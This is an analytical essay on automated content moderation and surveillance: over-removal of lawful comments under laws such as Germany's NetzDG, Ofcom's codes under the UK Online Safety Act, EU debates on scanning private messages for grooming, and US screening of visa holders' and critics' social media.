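In every sample, at least 87.5% of the deleted comments were lawful, and in Germany about 99% were. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, suggests that the NetzDG may be the reason, because networks that fear fines would delete more lawful comments. Its head, Jacob Mchangama, made the wider case against such laws in an article about the study (Mchangama (2024), in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*).

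Several of the study's figures fit this explanation badly. The NetzDG applied to Facebook as well as YouTube, yet comments disappeared half as often from the German Facebook pages as from the French ones, and France had no such law in force. Denmark had no equivalent law either, but an earlier study with a similar method found that 6.2% of comments disappeared from five Danish media pages on Facebook, and only 1.1% of those were illegal.

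Complaints under the Act can explain at most about a tenth of the deletions on the ten German YouTube channels. Those channels lost 23,070 comments in two weeks, which would come to about 300,000 in half a year. In the first half of 2023, complaints under the Act led YouTube to remove or block about 31,000 items on the whole site. The Act could still have had an indirect effect if YouTube made its automatic filters stricter to avoid complaints, but these data don't show whether it did.

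The main objection to the study is that platforms delete lawful comments because they are spam or break the platform's own rules. Meta and Google both forbid more than national law does. Spam, as the coders defined it, made up 29.5% of the deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages but none on the French YouTube channels. Spam cannot explain the German result, where more than 80% of the deleted comments were opinions that attacked no one.

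However, the coders could judge only the text, while Macdonald and colleagues describe tools that ignore the text and look at how old an account is or how much it posts. The war in Ukraine was a prominent subject of deleted comments in all three countries. If one person used 500 accounts to praise the invasion, a platform might remove all the comments because one person was behind them, and a coder who saw one of them would classify it as general opinion.

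The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and a commenter may only have wanted to correct a typo. Only 15 of the 60 pages published any rules for comments, so outsiders can't work out from the rules what the owners delete. The researchers watched each post for only 48 hours. If a network took five days to assess a complaint, as the NetzDG allowed in difficult cases, they would have missed the deletion.

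The study measured what share of deleted comments were illegal under criminal law. It supports the claim that most deletions on these pages removed lawful speech. It also suggests that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal, but testing that would require a sample of the comments that stayed up, and the lawyers read none of those. On the French YouTube channels, about 0.9% of all comments were both illegal and deleted, nine times the rate of one in a thousand in the worked example, though riots over the police killing of a 17-year-old took place during those two weeks.

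### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Since September 2023 the EU has collected data that distinguish between some of these causes. Platforms must submit a statement of reasons to a public database for each restriction they impose. Each statement records whether software detected the post, whether software made the decision, and whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms. Page owners and users who delete comments do not file statements, so the database covers only restrictions by platforms.

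Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), analysed 156 million moderation decisions that platforms reported over two months. The platforms detected and decided most cases automatically, although X said it used no automation. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. This difference probably reflects how the companies count decisions as well as how strictly they moderate.

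In the great majority of statements, the platform cites its own terms rather than the law. This supports the reply that platforms delete lawful comments for their own reasons, but doesn't prove it. A comment can break both the law and the terms, and a platform can more easily justify a deletion under its terms because it wrote them and no court has to agree. A platform may also have tightened its terms because it feared fines. The statements don't include the posts, so they can't be used to check how many were lawful.

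The database contains no appeals either. Platforms publish total complaints and reversals in separate reports, but these totals show only the minimum number of mistakes. Outside researchers could learn more if platforms gave them a random sample of deleted posts, each with the reason for its deletion.

### Two court rulings on deadlines and filters

In May 2020 the French parliament passed a law, named after the deputy Laetitia Avia, that required large platforms to remove obviously illegal hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report. It also gave hosting services one hour to take down terrorist content or child abuse material after an administrative order. The Constitutional Council struck down both rules on 18 June, before the law took effect.

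The Council's reasoning on the 24-hour rule was close to the account of incentives given above. Platforms would have to examine every report, however many arrived, and decide difficult legal questions within a day without a judge, and they would risk a penalty from the first failure. In the Council's view, these conditions could only encourage platforms to delete reported posts whether or not they were illegal. The Council rejected the one-hour rule because the administration alone judged what was illegal, and a service could not get a court ruling within the hour.

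In August 2022, however, France's Constitutional Council upheld the French law that applies the EU's one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content. The law lets services and authors quickly challenge a removal before a judge, although the content comes down first.

The second ruling concerned a rule in a 2019 EU directive that made platforms liable for users' copyright infringements unless they did their best to keep out works that rights holders had identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the rule as a threat to free expression. On 26 April 2022 the Court upheld it, accepting that large platforms could comply only by filtering uploads automatically, but it set conditions. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. Platforms also could not be obliged to block uploads if they would have to make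 their own legal assessment to recognise them as illegal.

Copyright filters compare an upload with a file that somebody has already supplied, but a hate-speech classifier has to assess a post without one. Even the more careful of GPT-4o's methods in von Cossel's test flagged five of 93 lawful posts. A law requiring platforms to block whatever such a program flagged would be hard to reconcile with the ruling, although the Court gave no figure for an acceptable error rate. The ruling limits what legislators can demand. It does not restrict a platform that chooses to run the same classifier under its own terms, although the platform still has a general duty under the DSA to take users' rights into account.

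### Britain's test for illegal content

Britain, which has left the EU, has no ban on general monitoring. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to take steps to prevent users from encountering certain kinds of illegal content, and to remove illegal content when they learn of it. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (2025), the internet lawyer Graham Smith sees a growing gap between this approach and the DSA. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety*.

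Section 192 of the Act also sets out how platforms must judge posts. A provider must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" every element of an offence, including the author's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. Ofcom notes that this threshold is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some posts therefore count as illegal content even though a court would acquit their authors, and a platform that removes them has judged them correctly under the Act.

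Suppose a footballer writes "I'm going to kill you on Saturday" on the public page of a friend who plays for a rival team. A moderator who opens the page may see that the teams play each other that day and leave the message up. A program that receives only the sentence has grounds to infer a threat and no sign of a joke. Section 192 of the Act requires providers to use all relevant information that is reasonably available to them, but what counts as reasonably available depends on their size and on whether a person or a program makes the judgement. A large network and a small forum could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the message and both comply with the Act.

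Smith argues that automated systems will always lack facts from outside the platform, that guilt depends on those facts for many offences, and that decisions made without them become arbitrary. Users also need to predict whether a platform will block what they plan to post. A defender of the Act could answer that losing a post is much less serious than a criminal conviction, so a lower standard is reasonable. The Future of Free Speech accepts this difference but points out that criminal courts offer procedural protections that platforms don't. Ofcom lets services remove more than the Act requires if their terms make this clear.

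The Online Safety Act covers far more than the big social networks, including volunteer-run forums. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cites the government's estimate that it applies to 25,000 British providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. Few services this small could build a classifier. Macdonald and colleagues report that many platforms buy ready-made tools from suppliers that face less oversight than the platforms do, and may use too few human reviewers.

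### What Ofcom recommends, as of December 2026

Ofcom writes codes of practice, and a platform that follows them has met its duties. Ofcom started with the easiest detection tasks and has postponed the hardest.

| Content | Detection method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images and web addresses | Matching against a list | In the code since December 2024, now extended to more services |
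| Intimate images shared without consent | Matching | Decided in May 2026 |
| Known terrorist material | Matching | Before Parliament since 16 November 2026 |
| New child abuse images | Software that recognises unlisted images | Before Parliament since 16 November 2026 |
| A wider range of harms | Software that detects new content | Consultation in spring 2027 |

The May decision appears in Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the measures in place. The November decisions, in Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, also include bans for users who share child abuse content and penalties for users who share other illegal content, so somebody wrongly flagged could lose an account as well as a post.

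The November measures are not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes, according to Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026). They therefore cannot apply before mid-January 2027. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), from the culture department (DCMS), lists a separate code for detecting new abuse images.

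Matching has fewer errors than classification, but the risk of a wrong flag depends on the material. Tools for terrorist content use perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints, so that a tiny change doesn't prevent a match. Macdonald and colleagues describe hundreds of visibly different versions of the 2019 Christchurch attack video in circulation. Possessing child abuse images is almost always a crime, so a correct match is nearly always a correct flag. But a still from the Christchurch video would match whether it appeared in propaganda or in a news report about propaganda.

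Ofcom's 2025 proposals went further and would have required certain larger platforms to look for suitable software to detect fraud, grooming and the encouragement of suicide, and to use it if it met Ofcom's criteria. Smith thought this requirement was too vague for platforms or users to predict what would be blocked. The November decisions do not cover this wider detection, which is the subject of the spring consultation.

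In 2025 Ofcom also proposed that platforms keep potentially illegal posts out of recommendation feeds until a moderator had cleared them. A narrower version from November applies to children's feeds. This measure is the most likely to involve text classifiers, because platforms must first identify the suspicious posts. Wrongly flagging a post does less harm than deleting it, since the post stays up, but the author is unlikely to notice that fewer people see it and so has no reason to appeal.

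Ofcom has a stronger power, which it cannot use yet, to order a service to use a particular accredited technology against terrorism and child abuse content. For child abuse content, the order can also cover private messages. According to Ofcom's implementation plan, the responsible minister must first set minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom must then set up a process to accredit tools that meet them. Ofcom sent its advice on the standards in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued advice to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. To be useful, the standards would have to specify precision and recall, not just accuracy, and the base rate at which testers measure them.

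For hate speech, Ofcom currently relies on users' reports. Ofcom (2026) announced that in October X submitted its first quarterly figures on how it handles reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. Smith writes that the Act satisfies nobody, since supporters call Ofcom too slow and too cautious and critics complain that over-removal is built in. If the spring consultation extends automated detection to stirring up racial hatred, platforms would need programs that can tell it from lawful abuse. Even the better models in the German tests often failed to do this.

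## The European Union: scanning private messages for the solicitation of children

Britain's regulator cannot yet order a service to scan private messages. In the European Union, email and messaging services may already scan them voluntarily for images of child sexual abuse and for adults who solicit children for sexual purposes (grooming). The companies run the software, but their reports reach the police. To find grooming, a program has to classify the text of conversations that the participants expected to be private.

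### How a program looks for grooming

Suppose an aunt planning a surprise party writes to her 14-year-old niece, "Don't tell your mum. Can you meet me on Saturday?" Some abusers also ask children to keep secrets and meet them in person.

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, detection tools rate such a conversation on several characteristics and combine the ratings into a probability that it is grooming. If the probability is above a threshold chosen by the company, the conversation can go to a human reviewer. Meta's classifier also uses metadata, such as who writes to whom. If the classifier has the two users' ages but no sign that they are related, the aunt's message could well score high.

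The Commission adds that these tools detect patterns but cannot deduce the substance of the content. This offers limited reassurance, because the program still processes the words, and a reviewer who checks a flag reads the conversation.

Known abuse images are much easier to find, because software only has to match their digital fingerprints against a list. It cannot detect images that are not on the list, but it rarely matches the wrong picture. The most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, has an estimated false-positive rate of at most one in 50 billion.

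New abuse images are not on any list, so companies also use classifiers to find them. Thorn, an American organisation that develops such software, says its classifier is 99% accurate, which the Commission equates with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the 99% is the share of flags that are right, the two figures are consistent only if about one in ten of the images searched shows abuse. Microsoft's tools identified about one in 370,000 of the items they processed in 2024 as abuse material. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful images would produce roughly 400 wrong flags for every correct one.

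### From a temporary exception to a disputed permanent law

EU rules protect the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 they have covered messaging apps. In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary regulation that exempts services from these rules when they search for child sexual abuse. Scanning is voluntary, but companies that scan must use sufficiently reliable technology, provide human oversight and a way to complain, and publish yearly figures. In 2024 the EU extended the exemption to April 2026.

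In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law to replace the temporary one. Under the proposal, a court or an independent authority could order a service to search for known images, new images and grooming. The draft also covered end-to-end encrypted messages (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). A service cannot read such messages in transit, so software would have had to check them on the user's own device before encryption, which is called client-side scanning. The European Parliament rejected this, and after years of negotiation the member states in the Council did too.

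On 26 November 2025 the Council agreed on a position that dropped the explicit duty to scan. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) think the text would still reward services for scanning and penalise those that refuse. If they are right, these services would face pressure similar to that on platforms that filter public posts to avoid fines.

Meanwhile, in March 2026, Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, and the interim regulation's exception lapsed that spring. In July Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, put the matter back on the agenda, a move as controversial as the scanning itself, according to ntv's *EU-Parlament stimmt nun doch für umstrittene Chatkontrolle* (2026). At this second reading, rejecting or amending the Council's text took 360 votes, so absences worked in the Council's favour. Members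 nevertheless voted to keep end-to-end encrypted messages out of the exception, including messages that are yet to be encrypted, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

The member states adopted the revived exception on 23 July, making voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages lawful again. The exception runs until 2028 and does not cover encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

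The permanent regulation is still under negotiation. According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the main dispute is whether services may voluntarily scan all users or must scan suspects. Parliament, which is more worried about privacy, wants mandatory scanning of suspects because an order can name a suspect, while a company that scans voluntarily checks everyone.

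| | Commission, 2022 | Council, 2026 | Parliament, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must services scan? | Yes, if ordered | No | Yes, if ordered |
| Whose private messages? | Those of all users the order covers | Those of all users, if the service chooses to scan | Those of individual suspects, with a judge's approval |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Exempt, but the Irish presidency has proposed dropping the explicit protection | Exempt |

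A sixth round of talks on 29 September settled the tasks of a new EU centre against child abuse but left the scanning of private messages unresolved. The Irish government, which chairs the Council, had proposed "search plans", in which a service would apparently describe its technology and its safeguards against errors. Rudl reports that even Germany's negotiators did not understand the term. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and one of the best-known opponents of the plans, credits public pressure and Parliament's firmness with preventing a deal to legalise mass scanning permanently (*Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, 2026).

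By late November, the Irish presidency was considering bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups directly, according to a German diplomatic report described by Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The presidency denied having contacted the group leaders. The next round of negotiations is planned for 8 December, and Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, thinks agreement is far from certain.

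Parliament also insists that services search only for known abuse material. If that limit applied to all scanning of private messages, it would rule out classifiers that detect grooming.

### What the companies' error rates measure

Five companies reported figures to the Commission for 2023 and 2024. Each calculated errors in its own way, and none gave separate error rates for each technology it used.

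| Company | Technology | How it calculated the error rate | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Fingerprint matching | Flags that reviewers did not confirm, as a share of all flags | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
| Yubo | Classifiers for grooming and new images | Flags on which moderators took no action, as a share of all flags | 20% | 13% |
| Meta | All tools combined | Items restored or account actions reversed, as a share of items acted on | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
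| LinkedIn | All tools combined | Account actions reversed, as a share of appeals | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) |
| Microsoft | All tools combined | None, for lack of data | – | – |

Only the figures from Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, involve a text classifier. Yubo confirmed 3,742 cases of solicitation in the EU in 2024. If all of them began with an automatic flag and 13% of such flags were wrong, moderators also opened about 560 harmless conversations.

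The European Commission converts the 13% into an "accuracy rate" of 87%, but the 87% is the precision. The report then mentions research in which programs reached an accuracy of 92%. That figure was measured over all decisions, so the two percentages are not comparable.

Yubo's result might not carry over to an ordinary messaging service. Teenagers use the app to meet strangers, so grooming is probably more common there than in family chats. If one conversation in 10,000 on a general service were grooming, a classifier that caught 90% of the cases could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 74,000 to match Yubo's precision. Anderson doubted that text alone could get error rates much below 5%. Yubo may do better by using other data, or by setting a high threshold and missing more cases, but it did not publish its recall.

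Google's figures differ from the estimate of one error in 50 billion because the two measure different things. The estimate is the chance that an unrelated picture matches the list. Google's rate also includes matches that its reviewers didn't consider abuse material, perhaps because the picture should never have been on the list. Similarly, Microsoft processed about 21 billion items in the two years and reversed decisions on 34 of them, although PhotoDNA's estimated rate implies less than one false match. Errors in the lists or in human judgement may matter more than errors in the matching.

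Meta's error rate counts only mistakes that Meta corrected, so it omits wrongly accused people who did not appeal or whose appeals failed. Users appealed decisions on about 254,500 items in 2023, and Meta restored about 4.6% of those items. LinkedIn's 0% error rate is uninformative because the company found only two images in 2023 and one in 2024.

The Commission concludes that reviewers confirm the overwhelming majority of automatically flagged material. It considers the appeal figures unusable because the companies did not explain what users had appealed against or why items had been restored. It also finds the data insufficient to say definitively whether the interim regulation is proportionate, but adds that there are "no indications" that it is not. This last statement is weak support for the regulation, because the companies did not say whether they scanned in the least intrusive way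 or had assessed the risks to users' data beforehand.

### From a company's report to a police file

All five companies send what they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that forwards reports to police forces abroad. Google, Meta and LinkedIn say they keep detected material for at most 12 months.

The German version of the same report, the European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025), gives the national figures. Reports to Germany rose from 136,437 in 2022 to 205,728 in 2024. The BKA, the federal police, judged that nearly half of the 2024 reports, about 99,000, did not involve a crime under German law.

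This share is far higher than any error rate the companies gave, but most of the reports concern images, so it is poor evidence of how accurate grooming classifiers are. It also does not prove that the software failed, because companies report what American law or their own rules forbid, and a holiday photograph of a naked toddler may break a platform's rules without being a crime in Germany. Whether the software erred or the rules differed, the police have the person's name and private picture.

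The reports also take up staff time. At the British rate of 500 alerts a year per employee, Germany's reports for 2024 would occupy about 410 people. In Denmark, reports rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024, from 7,556 to 10,918, while the number of cases police opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. The extra reports may still have been useful, since several reports can concern one suspect.

People can also remain locked out of their accounts after the police have cleared them. In 2022, The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police found no crime, but Google did not restore the account.

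### What scanning finds that nobody else would

Child-protection organisations argue that many cases would never be discovered without scanning. Other users can report a threat on a public page, but nobody else sees a private conversation between an abuser and a child, and the child may be too frightened or too attached to the adult to tell anyone.

The figures support part of this argument. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU for some months from December 2020, because the law had changed and the interim regulation was not yet in force. During that time, NCMEC's reports about the EU fell by more than half. Even if the BKA sets aside nearly half of the reports it receives, more than 100,000 a year remain. The European Commission says that police identified thousands of children in the period it examined.

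The evidence on grooming is weaker. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, but these reports can come from users as well as classifiers. A 2024 American law that requires companies to report such cases probably explains some of the increase. The Commission could not reliably establish how many children police identified or how many offenders courts convicted, let alone how many of those cases began with a text classifier. If companies stopped scanning when the exception lapsed in 2026, comparing cases from those months with earlier ones would help show the effect of scanning.

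### The case against scanning everyone

In a joint opinion of July 2022, the EU's data-protection authorities advised legislators to remove grooming from the proposed detection orders because they considered automatic scanning of text messages disproportionate. Their main objection was that a program would process the communications of people under no suspicion. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 to identify about 26,000.

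For fingerprint matching, a good reply is that a comparison that finds no match reveals nothing about the picture. The reply is weaker for text classifiers, because a wrong flag leads a stranger to read a conversation. This happened with about one flag in eight on Yubo in 2024. Some parents would accept this on an app where teenagers meet strangers but might object to it in their family's own chats.

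The German Bar Association rejects the argument that scanning is harmless because it is voluntary, since users don't choose to be scanned. It wants scanning limited to known material and allowed only when a judge has ordered it on concrete suspicion against an identified person. According to Rudl, the Council fears that such targeting would lead to fewer finds. It probably would, since police often learn of a suspect only through a find.

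The dispute over encryption is harder to settle with figures. Meta reported 3.6 million abuse items from EU users in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, after it had begun to encrypt Messenger chats by default. Encryption probably caused part of the drop, and abuse may not have become rarer. Supporters of encryption for everyone should accept that it hides some of these crimes, though services can still detect others through users' reports and metadata.

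Cryptographers answer that client-side scanning would put search software on the phones of people who rely on encryption for their safety, and that criminals or hostile states could exploit it. The installed list or model would also determine what the software searches for, so an operator could replace a grooming classifier with one for banned political speech, and users would be unlikely to notice. In Britain, matching has already spread from child abuse images to intimate images and is due to extend to terrorist material, though Ofcom consulted the public first and the material is illegal in each case.

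Reuter reports that the German Bar Association expects the Irish proposal to open the way to client-side scanning under the voluntary rules, because it would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages. Even without that protection, a company would have to choose to build such a scanner, and a messaging service that sells itself on privacy has little reason to do so unless regulators start treating refusal as a failure to protect children. Radio CORAX's *Trilogverfahren soll Einigung zur Chatkontrolle in der EU bringen* (2026) reports that an open letter of 1 December against the planned measures has 629 signatures from scientists and experts in security and privacy.

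## United States: screening the lawful speech of visa holders and critics

The European systems search for illegal messages, but much of what American agencies search for is legal. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects many expressions of opinion that would be crimes in Germany. The exceptions are narrow. The government can punish a call to break the law only if the speaker intends to set off lawless action right away and is likely to succeed. It can punish a threat only if the speaker at least knowingly ignored the risk that others would take it seriously.

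Suppose a foreign student posts, "ICE agents are thugs. See you all outside their office at six." Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully. A program that sorts posts by their attitude to ICE would correctly label this one negative. A more accurate program would not help the student, because officials can respond to a lawful post by opening an investigation or revoking a visa.

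### The software that ICE gave up

In the summer of 2017 ICE asked companies for software that would search social networks and other websites and predict which visitors and immigrants would commit a crime or a terrorist act. The software was also supposed to recognise a "positively contributing member of society", according to IAPP's *ICE drops machine learning extreme vetting tech request*. ICE called the plan the Extreme Vetting Initiative and expected the software to flag at least 10,000 people a year, according to Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement abandons machine learning to identify terrorists*.

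That November, 54 computer scientists and other experts on automated decisions wrote to Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security. They said they knew of no method that could reliably measure the traits ICE was interested in. They also warned that terrorist acts are so rare that even the most accurate model would flag a very large number of harmless people. On the same day, 56 civil-rights and privacy groups called the plan ineffective, discriminatory and a threat to free speech in a letter to Duke published by the Brennan Center for Justice (2017).

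ICE's target made false positives harder to avoid, because an agency that must produce 10,000 names cannot raise the threshold to get rid of them. If 100 visitors a year were planning violence, at least 9,900 people on the list would not be, however good the program was. ICE could have filled part of the list with ordinary visa violators, who are far more common, but it would have little need to read people's opinions to find them.

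ICE dropped the machine learning in May 2018. Its spokeswoman, Carissa Cutrell, told reporters that the programme had "shifted from a technology-based contract to a labor contract" after ICE asked industry and other agencies what current technology could do. Sharma (2019), on the legal website Lawfare, attributes the decision to public outrage. In August the department awarded General Dynamics a contract valued at $113 million to do the work under a new name, the Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative.

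*ICE Backs Down on “Extreme Vetting” Automated Social Media Scanning*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites a Washington Post report that ICE would probably ask for roughly 180 people to follow the posts of 10,000 visitors it considered high-risk. Each analyst would have about 56 visitors to watch and could spend roughly four working days a year on each. If the contract ran for five years, it cost about $2,300 a year per visitor.

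ICE planned a classifier and then hired people instead, which is rare for a state agency. The analysts could recognise sarcasm, which POGO doubted software could do, but they still had to decide whether an angry post about American foreign policy made someone a threat. ICE also kept the figure of 10,000. A Post reporter explained that this was just ICE's goal, although ICE said the analysts would have no quota.

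### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department, which issues visas, would use AI to check the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student-visa holders for signs of support for Hamas after its attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Its sources were unnamed senior officials, who called the programme "Catch and Revoke".

The department has not published the name of the software, the instructions staff gave it or any error rate. Amnesty International has named Babel X, a commercial tool for searching social media, as one the programme could use. Figures for the programme's size come from sources of very different quality and measure different things.

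| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Accounts that the department planned to review with AI | Unnamed officials, to Axios, March 2025 |
| More than 300 | Visas revoked so far | Secretary of State Marco Rubio, as a rough estimate, March 2025 |
| More than 5,000 | People on a list that ICE analysts checked in connection with campus protests | An ICE official, under oath, July 2025 |
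| 100 to 200 | ICE reports connected with student protests | The same official, under oath |
| About 6,000 | Student visas revoked on all grounds, 200 to 300 of them for alleged support for terrorism | The State Department, August 2025 |

Nobody has said publicly how many accounts the software reviewed or how many revocations began with its flags. Peter Hatch, the ICE official who testified, said most names on the list of 5,000 came from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators publish profiles of students and academics they consider hostile to Israel. So the best evidence about how officials found protesters concerns a list that people compiled by hand. ICE analysts wrote reports on only 2 to 4% of the names on that list.

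William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, heard the case in which Hatch testified. His *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025) describes how ICE's National Security Division read the analysts' reports and wrote to the State Department if it saw grounds for action. John Armstrong, the department's senior consular official, decided visa cases, while cases involving permanent residents went on to Rubio.

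Several people therefore reviewed each case, which can catch a program's mistakes but could not protect lawful speech, because the officials didn't have to ask whether the speech was illegal. In March 2025 the department revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to calls for divestment from Israel. Agents arrested her in the street. The Washington Post later reported that an internal State Department memo had found no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. She spent about six weeks in detention before a judge ordered her release. It is unclear whether software played any part in her case.

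The best-documented mistakes come from a parallel check that screened names rather than opinions. An ICE official testified in April 2025 that staff had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a criminal-records database and got about 6,400 matches. ICE then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their right to study. Some had only minor offences or charges that prosecutors had dropped. Suguru Onda, a Japanese doctoral student in Utah, had a fishing citation and speeding tickets. Students sued across the country, and ICE restored the records within weeks. Many of the students really were in the database, but ICE had acted before anyone judged whether their entries mattered.

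### Visa discretion, security and public posts

Under the US statute Young quotes, an official may revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion". Young notes that the statute has no exception for lawful speech. A separate provision lets the government deport people whose presence would harm foreign policy. That provision protects beliefs and statements that would be lawful in the United States, unless the secretary of state personally finds that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake. Before 2025 the government had used this deportation power only a few times.

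Officials conclude that a visa is a privilege and that they may consider what its holder says. Some case law supports them. In 1952 the Supreme Court allowed the government to deport former members of the Communist Party, and in 1972 it allowed the government to refuse entry to a Marxist scholar as long as it had a legitimate reason. But in 1945 the Court had written that freedom of speech extends to foreigners living in the country. Young relied on that view when he ruled that non-citizens who are lawfully present have the same speech rights as citizens. His ruling offers little protection to people applying from abroad for a first visa.

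Armstrong made the security argument, testifying that "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11," and Young acknowledged the pressure on such officials. An official who overlooks an attacker faces a national scandal, while one who wrongly revokes a student's visa faces at most a lawsuit. Revoking a visa can therefore look sensible even when the chance of danger is tiny, just as removing a post can to a platform that fears fines. Armstrong's argument is strongest for posts that announce or praise violence. It is much weaker for revoking visas over newspaper articles, unless such articles help to predict attacks, and the scientists who wrote to Duke doubted that anyone could make predictions of this kind.

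The government also argues that anyone may read a public post, and courts generally accept that people can expect little privacy in what they publish. Critics mostly object to why the government reads the posts. A police officer may listen in a public square, but the Constitution doesn't allow the officer to list people who criticise the police so that they can be punished.

### ICE's two monitoring units

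ICE also searches the posts of American citizens, whose right to free speech nobody disputes. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises an investigation by the Christian Science Monitor and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that two offices oversee the work. Homeland Security Investigations is ICE's detective branch, and the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) normally investigates misconduct by ICE's own employees.

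The stated purpose is to protect staff. ICE's *Statement of Objectives*, a contract document, calls for monitoring of threats against ICE employees and buildings, and against at least 15 specific targets, who can include employees' close relatives. It also covers "disruptions" to ICE operations, which could include a lawful protest outside an office.

ICE wanted to count criticism as well as threats. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Set Up A Social Media Dragnet* (2025) quotes a requirement to report the "total number of negative references to ICE found in social media". According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the final work statement, from May 2025, lists nine platforms and calls for contractors to rate posts about the agency as positive, neutral or negative. Contractors were also to track a user's emotions, topics and frequency of posting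 over days, weeks or months. Maxwell adds that they may use facial recognition, search for deleted posts and draw up psychological profiles.

A privacy assessment that ICE approved in August 2025 describes a narrower search, in which every tool in the two offices uses keywords connected with threats. The work statement is good evidence of what ICE asked for, and the assessment is good evidence of what ICE told the public, but neither shows what contractors do each day. Someone outside ICE could find out by reading the keyword list and a sample of the daily reports.

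In September 2025 ICE hired Amivero, a Virginia company, on an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years. Contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff. If they spent all their working time reading, at one minute a post, they would get through about 1.6 million posts a year. X users publish that many in under five minutes. Keywords or software must therefore select nearly everything the staff see, and the choice of keywords matters more than how carefully the staff read.

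Contractors prepare dossiers on the people they flag, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by YAC News. A dossier gives the person's name, workplace, date of birth, Social Security number, vehicle registration and criminal history where contractors can find them. ICE's privacy rules allow OPR to run searches on particular members of the public, whereas the German treaty on media regulators' search tools would forbid searching for a specific person's data.

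In June 2026, an ICE agent left Paigelynne Gonyea a voicemail about an Instagram post she had made in January, according to NPR's *She posted about ICE* (2026). Gonyea, who posts comedy and skincare reviews, had identified the agent who fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. Two agents then came to the polling station in Syracuse, New York, where she was working, and gave her a written warning. They asked her to sign it and delete the post, and she refused. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, later alleged that she had published the home address of the agent she had identified, which she denies. She has not been charged and has requested the evidence behind the warning. No public evidence shows whether ICE learned of the post through a program, a keyword search or a colleague's complaint.

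DHS denies trying to suppress free speech and says it investigates threats and the publication of officers' personal details. It cites an 8,000% increase in death threats against officers since Donald Trump returned to office, but would not give the annual count behind the percentage. The increase could be from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100, so the percentage alone does not show how much a national monitoring contract is needed. Lauren Regan, a lawyer who has represented several people under investigation, told the Journal that their posts were rude about ICE but contained "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients may not be typical, since people who have made serious threats are more likely to need a criminal defence lawyer than a civil-rights one.

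ICE's monitoring plans go beyond protecting its staff. Kiowa County Press' *How ICE’s plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* describes a plan for contractors to monitor social media around the clock and combine it with location and biometric data to help find people for enforcement.

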